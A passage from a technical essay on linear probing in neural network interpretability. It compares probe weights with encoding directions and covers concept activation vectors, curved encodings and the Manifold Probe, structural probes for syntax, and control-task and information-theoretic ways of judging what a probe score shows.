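The reason is that wᵢ·aᵢ, which equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, has to be about 1. If all the lengths are at most 1 and there is no error, wᵢ and aᵢ must be identical, and the vectors for different features must be at right angles. If the lengths can be up to 1.1, wᵢ and aᵢ can be 34 degrees apart. Long probe vectors amplify any random noise in x, so extreme cases may be uncommon in practice, although the definition of linear encoding allows them.

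The distinction also settles the question of which weights in a sparse autoencoder give a feature's true direction, the ones that detect the feature or the ones that add it back. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature can have a different direction for each.

### Concept activation vectors

In image recognition, researchers often use a probe's weight vector, which they call a concept activation vector (CAV). Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for a test called TCAV, which is meant to measure whether a concept such as "stripes" affects a network's decision. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate images with and without stripes and takes its weight vector as the direction of the concept. For each striped image, the test calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of images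 for which it would.

The test measures how the output changes when the representation moves as it would if the concept changed, so it needs the vector a. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows how wrong the score can be with w instead. In a simplified version of its two-neuron example, the network's output is x₁ − x₂, and the concept moves x along (1, 1), which leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the nuisance is uncorrelated between the neurons, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The best probe vector is then along (1, 4). A step in that direction lowers the output for every image, so the TCAV score is 0. If we swap the two variances, the probe vector is along (4, 1) and the score is 1, even though the concept has no effect on the output in either case.

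Pahde and colleagues tested this on real image classifiers by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing the parts of computer-generated birds. They found each concept's true direction by comparing the network's representations of the same image with and without the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the probe's weights were, although the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

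They also retrained networks to stop relying on the timestamps, using each kind of vector to specify what to ignore. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62 percent to 26 percent with the mean difference, but only to 54–60 percent with the weights of four kinds of linear classifier. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the choice of vector made little difference, and the share fell from 30 percent to 28 or 29 percent.

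However, the mean difference does not correct for confounds. In the confounded song example, the probe vector was 33 degrees from the encoding direction. Multiplying it by the covariance of x gives the mean difference, which is 58 degrees from the encoding direction, so this step increases the error.

*Probing the Probes* reports an experiment on how much CAVs depend on confounds. For each object, such as a horse, the researchers collected 50 images without a horse that the standard probe had misclassified as horse images. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without horses. Although the training data for these second probes contained no images of the object, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the standard probes. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with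 0.44 between the standard CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

In another test, the experimenters replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The accuracy of the usual classifier probes fell from 83 percent to 55 percent, and the accuracy of the mean difference fell from 80 percent to 54 percent. Both results were close to chance. Part of the drop may have come from the artificial look of the images, since even the best method tested, which used outlines of the objects during training, reached only 61 percent. But the mean difference had no advantage over the classifier weights.

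### Angles between probe vectors

The angles between probe vectors can differ from the angles between the encoding directions. This is a problem for some researchers, who fit probes for several concepts and use the angles between the probe vectors to infer how the network relates the concepts. In the "cat" and "happy" example, the two encoding directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while the two probe vectors have a similarity of −0.6. Because the encodings overlap, each probe has to subtract the other feature, so the probe vectors point away from each other. Someone who looked only at the probe vectors would wrongly conclude that the network encodes "cat" and "happy" in partly opposite directions.

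More generally, if two concepts are independent and their least-squares probes are fitted on the same inputs, w₁·w₂ is proportional to a₁ᵀΣₓ⁻²a₂. The angle between the two probe vectors therefore depends on both encodings and on how everything else in the dataset varies.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses such angles to study moral concepts in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides morality into six areas, such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each area, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from similar neutral ones. In a middle layer, the six probe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained on non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the model represents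 the moral areas as distinct but related.

The paper also repeats the analysis with mean differences. The average similarity in the first layer was 0.41 with mean differences and 0.22 with probe weights. The two methods' vectors for the same moral area had a similarity of about 0.7. With both methods, the similarities were positive on average, and the six directions did not fall into the two groups that the theory predicts, although the test was too weak to rule those groups out. But a figure such as 0.26 depends on the estimator and the dataset as well as the model.

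The choice of neutral sentences also affects how similar the probes are. When Reblitz-Richardson used one shared set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, instead of a matched set for each, the probes' average similarity was 0.53, twice that of the moral probes. The main comparison avoids this problem by using matched sentences for both groups, so the moral probes probably share something that the non-moral ones lack. It may be morality or the emotional tone of moral sentences, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test separately.

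The small training sample adds further uncertainty. Each probe learned weights for 2,048 activations from 64 sentences. In the later two thirds of the layers, refitting on random resamples usually gave vectors with a similarity above 0.8 to the original, but such resamples share most of their sentences with the original set. Directions computed from a separate collection of moral stories were much less similar to the original ones. In a larger OLMo model, where both sets of directions were mean differences, the similarities were between 0.07 and 0.21. The collection had only five stories per area, so noise could explain much of this gap.

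### Reading with w, changing with a

w is the right vector for reading a concept. A monitor that flags dangerous requests, for example, should use every neuron that improves its predictions, including those that only cancel noise. Pahde and colleagues likewise recommend classifier weights for determining whether an image contains a concept. With few examples, the mean difference may predict just as well.

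For describing how the representation changes with the concept, or for making that change, a is the right vector. Adding the encoding direction of "cat", (1, 0), raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" alone. Adding the probe vector (1, −0.75) raises "cat" by 1.56, but it also lowers "happy" by 0.94. To set a concept to a chosen value z*, we need both vectors. If w·a = 1 and the probe has no offset, the new representation is

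x + (z* − w·x)a

The probe vector measures how far the current value is from z*, and the encoding direction makes up the difference.

Many people nevertheless add probe vectors to representations to steer a model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well this works in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of vectors

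(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

which moves from discriminant analysis towards the mean difference as λ grows. For the six points, this is the series (4 + λ, −3) that ridge regression gave. They used each vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. To make the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength so that every vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

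For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best vector for detection was different from the best one for steering in all three models. Detection worked best when λ was about one to three times the average within-class variance, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance. In a repeat of the comparison at ten depths, the best steering vector was at least as close to the mean difference as the best detection vector in 59 of 60 cases.

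How well the best detection vector steered the models depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it shifted their preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a vector between the two was 27 to 56 percent more effective than the mean difference. This advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker computed the vectors from the same kind of text they used for steering. Their original mean difference had probably mixed sentiment with other features of the reviews. But the effect of steering also depends on how the later layers respond, so the vector that steers best is not necessarily the encoding direction.

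## Can a probe recover a concept that is not a single direction?

A single encoding direction suits a concept whose values run along a line. The days of the week instead form a cycle, since Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and language models often arrange them around a circle.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and encodes the day z, numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, as

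x₁ = cos(2πz/7)

x₂ = sin(2πz/7)

A least-squares probe for the number of the day makes these predictions:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prediction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

R squared is only 0.66, even though this example has no noise. The day number drops from 7 on Sunday to 1 on Monday, but the two days are adjacent on the circle, and no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can reproduce that drop. The probe therefore puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Probes for cos(2πz/7) and sin(2πz/7) each have an R squared of 1, and their outputs together identify the day.

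A linear probe computes w·x + b, so it can read out only those functions of z that are weighted sums of the encoding's coordinates, plus a constant. Which functions these are depends on the shape of the encoding. If the days of the week lie in order around a circle, for example, a straight line can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) fitted such a pair of probes to two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They had only 49 prompts, so they first reduced the representations to five principal components. They then moved the representation to another day's point on the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one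 from a prompt about that day.

They count a two-dimensional encoding as one concept, rather than two, if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the circle doesn't, because a point on it with a cosine of 1 must have a sine of 0.

### Straight probes for places and dates

The best-known probes for continuous concepts are those of Gurnee and Tegmark, who predicted coordinates and dates directly with ridge regression. As a check, they also trained a small nonlinear network with 256 neurons on the same representations. These are the R squared values on test data, 60 percent of the way through the layers:

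| Collection | Size | Llama-2-7b, linear | Llama-2-7b, nonlinear | Llama-2-70b, linear | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
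| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes did slightly better in some cases and worse in others. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a way that a linear probe can decode.

A linear probe can recover a concept even when the network doesn't encode it along a single direction. Suppose that a network encodes a date z in two neurons as the point (z, z²), so that the dates lie along a parabola. A linear probe can read z perfectly from the first neuron, and a nonlinear probe can't do better. But a second linear probe could read z² from the other neuron. A good score for z therefore shows only that z is one of the functions of the date that a linear probe can read.

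In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a linear probe can score almost perfectly on a representation that is far from linear. They drew pairs of numbers, transformed them with 256 random cosine functions, and passed the results through a small network with a 1,024-dimensional representation. Linear probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether the network had random weights or had been trained to output the numbers. They then reversed the regression and predicted the representation from the two numbers. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, a linear function of the numbers accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the representation, and the points lay on a flat plane. In the random network, it accounted for about 20 percent, and the points lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

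This reverse score is harder to interpret in a language model, where most of the variance in x comes from other concepts. To find the shape of one concept's encoding, we need a method that separates that concept from the others.

### How the Manifold Probe works

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release date. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, learns the target together with the weights. It looks for all the functions of the date that a linear probe can recover and uses them to reconstruct the curve.

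The method writes the encoding φ(z) as a sum:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each f turns a date into a number, and each u is a vector in the space of representations. A straight encoding needs only one term, in which f is the date itself and u points along the encoding direction a. The circle of days needs two terms, with cosine and sine as the functions f.

The first stage looks for a function f, a probe vector w and an offset b that minimise the average of

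(f(z) − w·x − b)²

Without further conditions, the best solution would set everything to zero, so Modell requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After finding the best function, the method searches for the next one only among functions uncorrelated with the first, since otherwise it would find the same one again.

To see why this recovers the encoding, suppose w is fixed. The best f then gives each date the probe's average output over all inputs with that date. Nuisance semantics that are independent of the date add only a constant to these averages, so f depends only on the encoding of the date. Modell proves that, with unlimited data, the first d functions account for the whole curve, where d is the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

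The second stage finds the vectors u by regressing the representation on each function. Because each f has a variance of 1, this gives

u = average of f(z)(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average representation. The result is the covariance of each neuron with f, as in the correction that Haufe and colleagues proposed. Each w is thus a probe vector for one function of the date, and each u is the matching encoding direction.

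For a yes-or-no concept, the only function of the label with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is the label shifted and rescaled, up to sign. The first stage is then an ordinary regression probe, and the reconstructed step from φ(0) to φ(1) is exactly the difference of class means.

### Smoothness and the eigenvalue problem

With a limited number of songs, a very flexible f could take a different value for every date and fit the noise. Modell builds f as a weighted sum of smooth bumps called cubic B-splines,

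f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + β_m h_m(z)

with 280 knots, the points where the pieces of the curve join, between 1950 and 2020. That is about four per year, far more than the function should need, and a penalty then discourages it from bending. The full quantity to minimise is

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The second term is the ridge penalty on the probe's weights. In the third, f″ is the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply f bends. For a straight line f″ is zero, so a large λ_f pushes f towards a linear function of the date.

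This problem has an exact solution. For any given β, the best w is the ridge solution with the values of f as labels. Substituting it leaves an expression in β alone, βᵀMβ, which has to be as small as possible while f keeps a variance of 1. Here

M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S

A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ

H is the table of bump values, with one row per work, and X is the table of representations, both with their averages subtracted. Multiplying a column of labels by A gives the ridge predictions, so I − A leaves the part that ridge regression misses. S holds the penalties for bending. The solutions satisfy

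Mβ = νΣβ

with Σ = HᵀH/n for n works. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. The eigenvector with the smallest ν gives the most predictable function, the one with the next smallest ν gives the second, and so on.

If both penalties are zero, this is canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of variables measured on the same examples and finds a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Here the two sets are the activations and the bumps. The squared correlation between the sums is 1 − ν/n, which is the probe's R squared on the training data.

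In practice, Modell finds the solution by alternating between two ridge-type regressions, one that fits w to the current f and one that fits f to the probe's current output. This procedure converges to the same answer under mild conditions and makes it easy to choose new penalties for each function along the way.

### Decades and states in Llama 2-7b

Modell applied the method to the 29,503 dated works and to 17,381 places in the United States, training on half of each. For the places, z has two coordinates, so the encoding is a sheet instead of a curve. The bumps cover a grid of latitudes and longitudes.

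In every layer of Llama 2-7b, the most predictable function of the release date was very close to the date itself, and its test R squared closely followed that of a regression that predicted the date directly. For places, the best function scored higher than either latitude or longitude, and three functions of location were much more predictable than the rest. The date is therefore a natural choice of variable to probe for, but latitude and longitude are not quite the functions of location that the model encodes most readably.

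The later functions are harder to interpret one by one. Many sets of functions describe the same curve, because we can rotate the f's among themselves and rotate the u's to match. Modell took the top five functions of time and the top 32 of location from layer 16 and applied a varimax rotation, which favors functions that are close to zero over most of their range. The rotated functions of time roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Many of the rotated functions of location pick out a single state.

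The five rotated functions of time have test R squared values of 0.444, 0.423, 0.391, 0.369 and 0.338, which average 0.39. Rotation doesn't change the total squared error, so the five original functions must have about the same average. If the first one scores close to the 0.788 that Gurnee and Tegmark found for dates a few layers later, the other four average only about 0.3. The curve bends, but a probe recovers position along the bends much less reliably than it recovers the date.

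The state functions also bear on the objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised against their own maps, that a network might represent only which region a place is in. If so, we would expect a function that is high in Texas and low elsewhere. But a linear probe could also read out that function from a sheet that bends through enough dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured something in between, a mesh in which the network represents each place as a combination of nearby reference points, at several scales. The Manifold Probe can't distinguish these possibilities, because its penalty favours smooth functions whether or not the network's encoding is smooth.

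There is some evidence that Llama-2-7b does not encode each decade as a separate direction. When Gurnee and Tegmark removed a whole decade of songs, films and books from the probe's training data, the probe's error on that decade rose only from 0.147 to 0.158, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that relied on a separate direction for each decade could not have placed the missing one.

### Steering along the curve

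Modell used points on such curves to shift the model's answers about release years. Modell fitted a three-dimensional curve at each of the 32 layers, in the same way as before, and chose 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade. For each of 70 target years, Modell added 100φ(z) to the representation of the title's last token and measured the probability that the model would complete a prompt about the release date with a year within two years of the target.

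The effect was strongest at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade the work came out, and was gone by layer 20. It also varied a lot with the target year. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

This is good evidence that the fitted directions affect the model's behavior, but weaker evidence for the curve itself. The second stage estimates φ(z) at its natural size, so multiplying it by 100 moves x much further than any real difference in release date would. Modell compared the results with unsteered runs, which doesn't show whether following the curve works better than moving along a straight line.

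### What the method needs

The Manifold Probe also assumes additivity and independence, and if either fails, the curve includes whatever else changes with the date. The same applies to places. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection came with a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". They built the US collection partly from the same records, so some of the state functions may reflect a state's name in the text.

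The method also needs many more examples than dimensions. Llama 2-7b's representations have 4,096 dimensions, and Modell trained on half of each dataset, about 14,750 works and 8,690 places, or 3.6 and 2.1 examples per dimension. The largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples. When fewer are available, Modell suggests first reducing the representations to their main principal components, which loses any part of the encoding that lies outside them.

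Even with enough data, we should be careful about interpreting a single function. The functions must be uncorrelated, and whether they are depends on how many works the dataset has from each year. A collection with more recent songs would therefore give different functions, although they would describe the same curve.

### Does the space between the values mean anything?

A fitted curve is always continuous, so it may pass through points that don't correspond to anything in the network. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the representations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the layer 2 representation around the curve at a constant speed. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

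Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might encode time continuously. Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fall between the days. They found the same kind of shift for clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day along the curve changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step outside the plane of the circle, in the direction that separated late from early times, changed it by more than an hour.

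In ordinary web text, the representations of each day of the week were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

Release dates may behave differently, because they take thousands of values between 1950 and 2020, so the gaps along the curve are smaller. But the days of the week show that a good fit is not enough to establish this, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts for later work.

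A curve fitted to one concept can also belong to a different one. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for circles, helices and other shapes in three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve for the last digit could be the curve for that product. To check, they removed the directions of such related concepts from the representations and fitted the shapes again. The evidence for the shape became stronger in 19 percent of 1,330 cases, and they classified the other 81 percent as inherited from a related concept. This test is strict, since a digit that depends entirely on another quantity should fail it even if the network uses the digit separately.

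### Other ways to find a curve

Simpler methods divide the range of z into bins. Modell mentions earlier work that trains a separate linear classifier for each bin. The weights of those classifiers are probe vectors, so they don't directly trace the encoding. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for recovering concepts with several values, includes a method that averages the representations for each value, projects the averages onto a few principal components and draws a spline through them. Under independence the averages estimate the encoding, but each one uses only its own bin's examples, whereas with Modell's smoothness penalty each estimate also draws on examples from neighbouring dates. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, which Barez and colleagues list among the alternatives, looks for a projection in which similar concept values lie close together.

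Sparse autoencoders can find curves that nobody has labelled, but they split each curve into pieces. Two dictionary entries, each a direction, would be enough to describe a circle, but most points on it would need both at once. Training penalises using several entries together, so the autoencoder tends to learn many entries that each cover a short stretch of the curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for the depth of nested brackets in Gemma-2-2B. One entry responds at depth 0, others peak at particular depths, and one rises steadily with depth.

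To recover concepts that a dictionary had split across several directions, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They found few other interpretable shapes and were not sure whether few exist or their method missed them.

### Trees and relations

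Some properties belong to a pair of words instead of a single one. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", grammar links "chef" directly to "was", while "store" is four links away from it, although it stands next to it in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two words' representations,

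‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe is linear in the sense that B is a fixed matrix applied to every word.

Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of links between two words. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words four links apart are at a distance of √4 = 2, and the squared distance is 4. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, recovers the tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. A second matrix, fitted to each word's depth in the tree, shows which word in a linked pair is higher up.

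With this method, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5 percent of the links in test sentences from layer 15 of the larger version of BERT. The score depends on the probe's form as well as the network. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with a simple parser that has the same number of parameters. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, but the structural probe ranked the distances better.

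The distance between two words can show that they are related, but not how. The polar probe also uses the direction from one word to the other to identify the type of relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the probe for grammar. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues extended it to relations described in a text, such as "The ball is left of the plane". They trained B together with one direction for each type of relation, so that "left of" should correspond to the same direction for every pair of objects.

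Related words tend to appear close together in such descriptions, which would confound the results. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore ended each text with a list of the objects in a fixed order and probed the words in that list. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.8, and the correlation for relation type was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both were close to zero in a network with random weights. The correlations fell as descriptions grew longer, and for two of the five kinds of structure, adding two entities more than halved the correlation for relation type.

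The polar probe also can't represent every structure exactly, even if the network does. In a family tree, your mother's father and your father's mother are different people. But if "mother of" and "father of" are each a fixed step, taking both leads to the same point in either order.

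## What does a high probe score prove?

If a probe scores well on held-out inputs and no confound explains the result, then a weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept. The score alone doesn't prove that the network has learned to represent the concept, which is what people usually want to conclude. The probe may have learned to compute most of the concept during its own training, or almost any large set of activations might have given the same score.

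### Random labels as a control

A probe could use x only to recognise a word, then output the label it memorised for that word. This would work well for parts of speech, because most English words are nearly always the same part of speech. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because new sentences consist mostly of words that were in the training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, such as "preposition" for "dog", which the word keeps in every sentence. The random labels have about the same frequencies as the real ones. The network's training could not have encoded these labels in x, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus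 its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language network from 2018 with two layers above its word vectors. The probes had to choose among 45 parts of speech and trained on 39,832 sentences. These are the accuracies for the first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
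| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on random labels, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorisation. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task but cut accuracy on random labels by 12 points. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off activations during training, didn't help the neural probe. Even the linear probe learned random labels for most words, so using a linear probe limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it.

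The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The neural probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, but the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural probe combined two separate clues, the plural ending and the word's place in a name, into a distinction that the network did not encode.

A harder task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. Its control rule attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A neural probe got 92.3 percent right on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0 and 82.4 percent. Choosing the bilinear probe for its selectivity lowers accuracy on the real task by about three points, and some of that difference may reflect syntax that the network encodes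 nonlinearly.

Control tasks suit properties of words, as Belinkov points out, but it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. For example, if each of Modell's songs, films and books had its own random date, no probe could predict the dates of unseen titles, so the control would not measure memorisation. Giving each artist a random date would be closer to a control task for words, because artists recur.

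### The best layer depends on the measure

Researchers had generally found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for parts of speech. Selectivity reverses the order. The table also includes an untrained network, which applies random weights to ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Representation | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
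| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there gets some of its accuracy from word identity. The second layer's probe has less access to word identity, so it must be getting the part of speech from something else in x. Its accuracy is hardly better than with random weights, but that doesn't show that training added nothing.

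But this doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A layer's selectivity rises whenever words become harder to identify, even if parts of speech become no easier to read. Accuracy on parts of speech fell slightly between these two layers. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials.

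### How powerful should a probe be?

Selectivity favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They start from the idea that probing estimates the mutual information between x and z. A probe's average loss on new data has two parts:

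loss = H(z | x) + D

H(z | x) is the uncertainty about z that remains once x is known, and no probe can remove it. D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. If H(z) is the uncertainty before seeing x, it follows that

I(z; x) ≥ H(z) − loss

For English parts of speech, H(z) was 3.61 bits, and a deep neural probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The representation therefore contains at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A weaker probe would have a larger D and so give a looser bound.

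On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the information or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can't predict z from x unless x contains information about z. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, and knowing the words is a large part of knowing a language.

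Their argument has the awkward consequence that a sentence's vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the text does. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the sentence and analyse it from scratch. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", a term that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies to probes. A strong enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, even though the retina itself doesn't recognise objects.

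Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation, and they ask for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Their own results show why one is needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. BERT's vectors should in theory contain at least as much information, but the probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. For Basque, the loss was higher with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29 bits). With limited training data, even the strongest available probe partly measures how easy the information is to learn.

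Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, using the same equation to defend the original question. When one loss is lower than another, the representation may contain more information, or the probe may have come closer to the true probabilities. This is right for comparisons between scores, but a single low loss does show that the information is present in x, because both terms of the equation must be small.

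Zhu and Rudzicz also argue, less convincingly, that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' control, which replaces the representation instead of the labels. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of x, but large neural probes on ELMo's first layer predicted such labels with more than 90 percent accuracy. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria based on the two controls was only 0.09 to 0.16. The correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion were just as weak.

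Other proposals avoid choosing a single level of probe complexity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at each level. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends using a probe with the same structure as a component of the network to learn what that component could extract from x. By this principle, a linear probe is right for the last layer, where the network's own readout is linear, but not necessarily for earlier layers.

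*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers two networks that always give the same output. Their final representations can still differ by a linear transformation and a shift, which the readout undoes, so a family of probes should work equally well on both. Linear probes do, since changing w and b can also undo the transformation and shift. With a ridge penalty, this is no longer exactly true, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights.

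### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe predicts and how much effort it takes to predict that well. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely labels, each one takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

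Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also include the bits needed to give it to him. The online code includes them indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob then train the same probe on them with the same random seed, so they get the same weights. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block of labels, and both retrain on everything sent so far, which roughly doubles at each step. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, most of the labels take few bits to send. A memorising probe has to see each word before it can predict that word's label, so its code is longer.

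The alternative is a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits to send, and training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the same ELMo data, using a neural probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. These are the results with the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
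|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to send. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real labels. Training with the variational code also removed units the probe did not need. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

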